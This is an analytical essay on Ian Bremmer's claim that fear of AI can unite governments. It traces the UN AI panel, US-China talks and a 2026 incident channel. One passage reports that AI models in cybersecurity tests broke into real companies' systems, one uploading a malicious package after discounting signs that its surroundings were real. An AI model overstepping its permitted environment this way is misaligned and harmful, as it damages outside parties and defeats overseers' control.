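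For workers, Bremmer wants local trials of basic income and an honest appraisal of the results. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, he also calls on governments to accept the need for stronger safety nets and a guaranteed income. One large American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Results published in 2024 showed that the recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group. Because such trials take place while jobs are available, they can't show what would happen if AI removed a large share of those jobs, or how a government would then pay for a basic income.

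Bremmer says he isn't naive enough to expect most American lawmakers to back any of this, and he looks to states and cities instead. He is similarly modest about international action in the *Horizons* essay, which doesn't mention the WDO and relies on EU regulation and the participation of technology companies. Judging by the Irish fines, EU regulation is the most practical of his proposals.

### The 2023 redesign

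In August 2023 Bremmer published a new design for AI governance in *Foreign Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) starts from five principles. Governance should be precautionary, requiring developers to show that a system is reasonably safe. It should be agile enough to change as AI changes, and inclusive enough to bring in companies as well as states. It should also be impermeable, meaning that it has no gaps, and targeted, with different tools for different risks.

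Impermeability is the biggest departure from the WDO. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the weakest participant. If five countries lock up a dangerous model and a sixth lets somebody publish it, everyone can have it. Climate change is different, because five countries' emissions cuts still help even if a sixth country makes none. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore think a club of democracies isn't enough and want all the major AI powers to take part. They want countries to be able to join easily and to lose out if they leave, but they don't explain what those countries would lose. Under the 2019 plan, countries that stayed out would have lost access to Western markets, but that threat works poorly against the United States.

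They propose three arrangements. A global scientific body would assess AI and its risks, keeping the IPCC-style half of the 2019 plan. The United States and China would work to prevent an arms race and the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps with a third party monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to emergencies and could take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so. The focus has largely shifted from privacy and intellectual property, which the WDO was meant to address, to dangerous models.

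Companies also get a formal role. The WDO would only have regulated them, but here they would attend summits and sign agreements. States would keep the final veto, and Bremmer says in *The AI power paradox*, a video about the article, that companies wouldn't get equal votes. Having companies sign agreements partly answers The New Republic, because each signatory makes its own promise. But the formal role also lets companies help write the rules that bind them. The article warns against this danger, though one of its authors was running a company that stood to gain a seat.

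The emergency board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crash by strengthening an older forum. This is a good precedent for Bremmer's theory. In the video he points out that Americans, Chinese and Europeans still work together in such institutions because a financial collapse would seriously harm them all. But the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, who carry out its recommendations through their own laws, so it offers no precedent for ordering the takedown of an AI model. An order would also do little once people had copied the model. The article notes that Meta's first Llama model leaked within days of its release, and that such models are easy to copy and can run on cheap rented computers.

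Bremmer concedes in the video that cooperation between Washington and Beijing looks like the hardest part. He wants officials and companies to discuss the plans in advance so they have tools ready when the first crises arrive. This is a sensible addition to the book's theory, since frightened governments rarely have time to design an institution. But it fits badly with the precautionary principle, which, like Kokotajlo's warning, calls for action before the first crisis. Bremmer and Suleyman admit that few powerful groups want to contain AI.

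## Whether fear of AI has brought governments together

Most reviewers of *The Power of Crisis* accepted Bremmer's list of dangers but doubted that they would lead to cooperation. Kirkus Reviews praised the clear prose and called his solutions "sensible, if not likely", because they depend on government action, self-sacrifice and tolerance, all in short supply. Publishers Weekly liked the historical examples but found the route to international consensus vague. Rachman had similar doubts about the hopeful ending in the review excerpted on Book Marks.

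Maheen Riaz, a graduate student at the University of Karachi, objected more directly in the *Journal of European Studies* in 2025, arguing that crises can just as easily deepen divisions and encourage isolationism, as Covid-19 did. Bremmer partly agrees. He told PBS NewsHour that the pandemic left the United States more divided, both internally and from China. But he attributes this to the pandemic being too small a crisis, and he told The Hub that the 6 January attack on the Capitol had also been too small to change how politicians behaved.

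Bremmer can give this answer after every failure, because he can call a crisis the right size if governments cooperate and too small if they don't. The theory can be tested only if somebody states the conditions first and then checks them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, offered a stricter list of conditions on Bremmer's own programme, and fear doesn't supply any of them. According to GZERO Media, she told him that using a crisis for change requires the right time horizon, the right group of countries and very specific goals.

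The New Republic's reviewer made a similar complaint about the book's "bold prediction" that Europe, the United States, China and others will work together on the three threats. He said this is hardly a prediction, because they already cooperate on parts of all three. He also thought it an "excruciatingly safe bet" that polarisation and China's rise would make agreement harder. He compared the book with Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), which argues that private interests used crises to push through policies that suited them. Bremmer hopes governments will use crises for better ends, but in the reviewer's view he neither identifies nor challenges the corporations standing in the way. It is unfair to say that he doesn't identify them, since he calls technology companies sovereign. The criticism that he doesn't challenge them is fairer, and it matters for AI because a frightened government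 will probably adopt whatever plan is ready, and technology companies already have plans of their own.

### Cooperation without trust

Bremmer's best reply, from his 2022 *Future Hindsight* interview, is that once everybody agrees on what a problem is, they can act separately and still move in the same direction. China spends heavily on solar power and electric cars, so an American politician who cares nothing about the climate supports clean energy too, for fear that China will become the energy superpower. Bremmer calls this competition "virtuous". He also pointed to the EU's data and privacy rules, which other countries and American states copy.

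This is a good answer on climate, but it doesn't apply well to AI. Countries that race to build solar panels are building the remedy, whereas more powerful AI is the source of the danger. An American politician who fears that China will become the AI superpower will want American companies to go faster. Competition might still help in places, for instance if customers prefer models that don't take reckless actions. But agreement on the facts is enough only if each side's selfish response also helps the other.

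Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) for a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither government has to take the other's word. This deals with the race better than Bremmer's reply does, but it requires the two governments to sign an agreement, which his reply was meant to avoid.

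### Agreement on the facts

In the same interview, Bremmer said the institution that most excited him was an intergovernmental panel on AI. He thought it could happen in two to three years and said UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported it. This was a good forecast. Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, with Bremmer as a member. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The body also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet.

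The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, just under three years after the interview. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel resulted directly from the advisory body's recommendation. Bremmer therefore helped make his own forecast come true. That is to his credit as an advocate, but it makes the panel weaker evidence that fear alone produces institutions.

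The panel's 40 experts assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a report every year. They can't inspect a laboratory or tell a company to stop. Even so, the consensus behind the panel lasted less than six months. The EU's spokesman had welcomed that consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as Newsday reported.

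The vote supports Bremmer's claim that institutions can form even when Washington and Beijing disagree. But the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, opposes the body that is supposed to establish the facts about AI.

The experts delivered a preliminary report in July 2026. They warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. The co-chairs, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, described the report as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere, according to Mila (2026), the institute Bengio founded. Guterres told governments, "Do not wait," in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

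But the panel lacks the government approval that mattered most to Bremmer in the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which is why he can point to their agreement on the science. The AI experts serve in a personal capacity, as the United Nations explains, and governments only receive their findings. This protects the report from political vetoes, but it also means that no government has endorsed it.

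Governments also want different things from the panel. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". Developing countries have made similar requests throughout. These debates support Riaz's objection that Bremmer's remedies are Western and may not account for the needs of the Global South. Many governments fear being left without AI at least as much as they fear AI itself. The panel has no binding powers, and fear of AI was only one reason for creating it.

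### Shared exposure

The danger became easier to see in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

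Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Similar failures at three competing companies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one of them. A model with internet access can also reach a network in any country, so every government has some reason to worry. But the break-ins led to nothing on the scale of the 2008 crash, Bremmer's example of shared exposure. All three companies are American, so Beijing can easily treat the incidents as an American failure. A week before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country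 saw the other as the problem.

Alarm rose among the people building AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over risks he considered reckless. A senior safety researcher at the company put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had also scaled back its development.

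Bremmer told The Hub in 2023 that there was "no pause button" and dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause as an attempt to catch up. Two companies have since adopted something like a pause without a treaty, but they can end it whenever they like. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and OpenAI was still releasing new models in November.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. Falling behind weighs more heavily on a leader because it would hurt only that leader's country, whereas a catastrophe would hurt both. The government would also notice falling behind much sooner, while analysts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

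### The incident channel

The United States and China are the hardest and most important case for Bremmer's theory. Their talks on AI began before the 2026 incidents. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue in November 2023, and officials held one round in Geneva the following May, according to a background paper from Fudan University. Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first under Trump and said they were expected to cover both the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions of the AI race. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams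 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a second round of talks for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments didn't even use the same name for the technology. As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, the White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

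The obvious comparison for the AI channel is the 1963 hotline, the best of Bremmer's historical cases. The hotline agreement specified the equipment at each end and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The plan for the AI channel is much vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but by 17 November nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

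A warning about AI is also harder to send than a warning about missiles. In 1963 each government controlled its own weapons and would normally know if one had gone astray. With AI, a company would probably discover a problem first and would have to tell its government, which would have to admit a weakness to its main rival.

More hopefully, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which includes his comments, also reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The channel is for now an agreement to talk, but it will become a small institution if officials staff and use it.

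Sources disagree about whether fear of AI put it at the top of the agenda. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes its place there to concern about catastrophic risks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

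Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, more than two months before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the disclosures can't explain the dialogue. But the disclosures may well explain the incident channel, which is designed for that kind of event. The channel is the closest match to Bremmer's mechanism so far, because it shows rivals responding to a common danger by cooperating on one narrow problem.

### Warnings and restrictions

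Other governments have also begun to use the language of fear. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Fear is the stated motive, but the compact is still a proposal, and because the G20 works by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could block it. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This order would delay the bill, which is the only binding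 limit that Britain could adopt alone.

The Chinese warning is more surprising. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't oblige any company to act, but it names the same danger that worries Burnham, loss of control, which is some evidence of agreement on the facts. Bremmer had left that danger off his own list in 2023.

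The only binding limit among these measures came from rivalry. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get round earlier controls. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The rule could therefore slow some advanced AI more than any of the talks have, but the United States adopted it out of fear of China, and China has not agreed to it.

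The accusations of September 2026 came from the same rivalry. About two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The accusation imposed no limits on anyone, and the dispute was more about competitive advantage than safety.

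Restrictions like these don't rule out cooperation. The United States embargoed technology exports to the Soviet bloc while negotiating arms control with Moscow. Frequent meetings, though, are poor evidence of cooperation. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France and the UN brought its 193 members together in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes these summits as a sign of growing division.

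### Bremmer's view in 2025 and 2026

Bremmer has become less hopeful about governments, but his view of the danger has changed little. Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) ranked the G-Zero first and compared the period with the 1930s and the early Cold War. It ranked AI eighth, as did Eurasia Group (2026). These rankings are consistent with the book, because the annual list covers the political risks of a single year, while the book ranks threats to the whole species. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026), Bremmer and his co-author, Cliff Kupchan, still called the AI boom the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has created, "with next to no governance, alignment, or coordination".

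Eurasia Group's *AI eats its users* (2026) predicted that in 2026 leading AI companies, under pressure to earn revenue and with no guardrails, would adopt business models that threaten social and political stability. They would repeat what social media companies had done, but faster and on a larger scale. The prediction extends Bremmer's 2022 complaint about untested algorithms to chatbots.

Bremmer has revised some of the assumptions behind his hope. In 2022 he expected American political dysfunction to stay much as it was. In January 2026 he ranked a "US political revolution" as the year's greatest risk and said the United States was unwinding its own global order. He had also expected Europe to lead on technology rules, but Eurasia Group's *Top Risks of 2026* (2026) warned that Europe could become a client with no global influence in digital technology.

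His position on China is less clear. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) dismissed imminent conflict between the two powers as a "red herring" for the year. By August he was arguing that almost nobody was governing AI, according to GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026). GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) summarises his argument on 28 September, days after the incident channel was announced, that the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation on AI instead of cooperation. These positions are compatible, since governments can avoid a war and still fail to cooperate on AI.

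In November Bremmer interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, for GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). Buchanan argued that stronger regulation was urgent and that the race with China was making it harder to slow down AI. By contrast, Bremmer had hoped in 2022 that competition could be useful even between countries that didn't trust each other.
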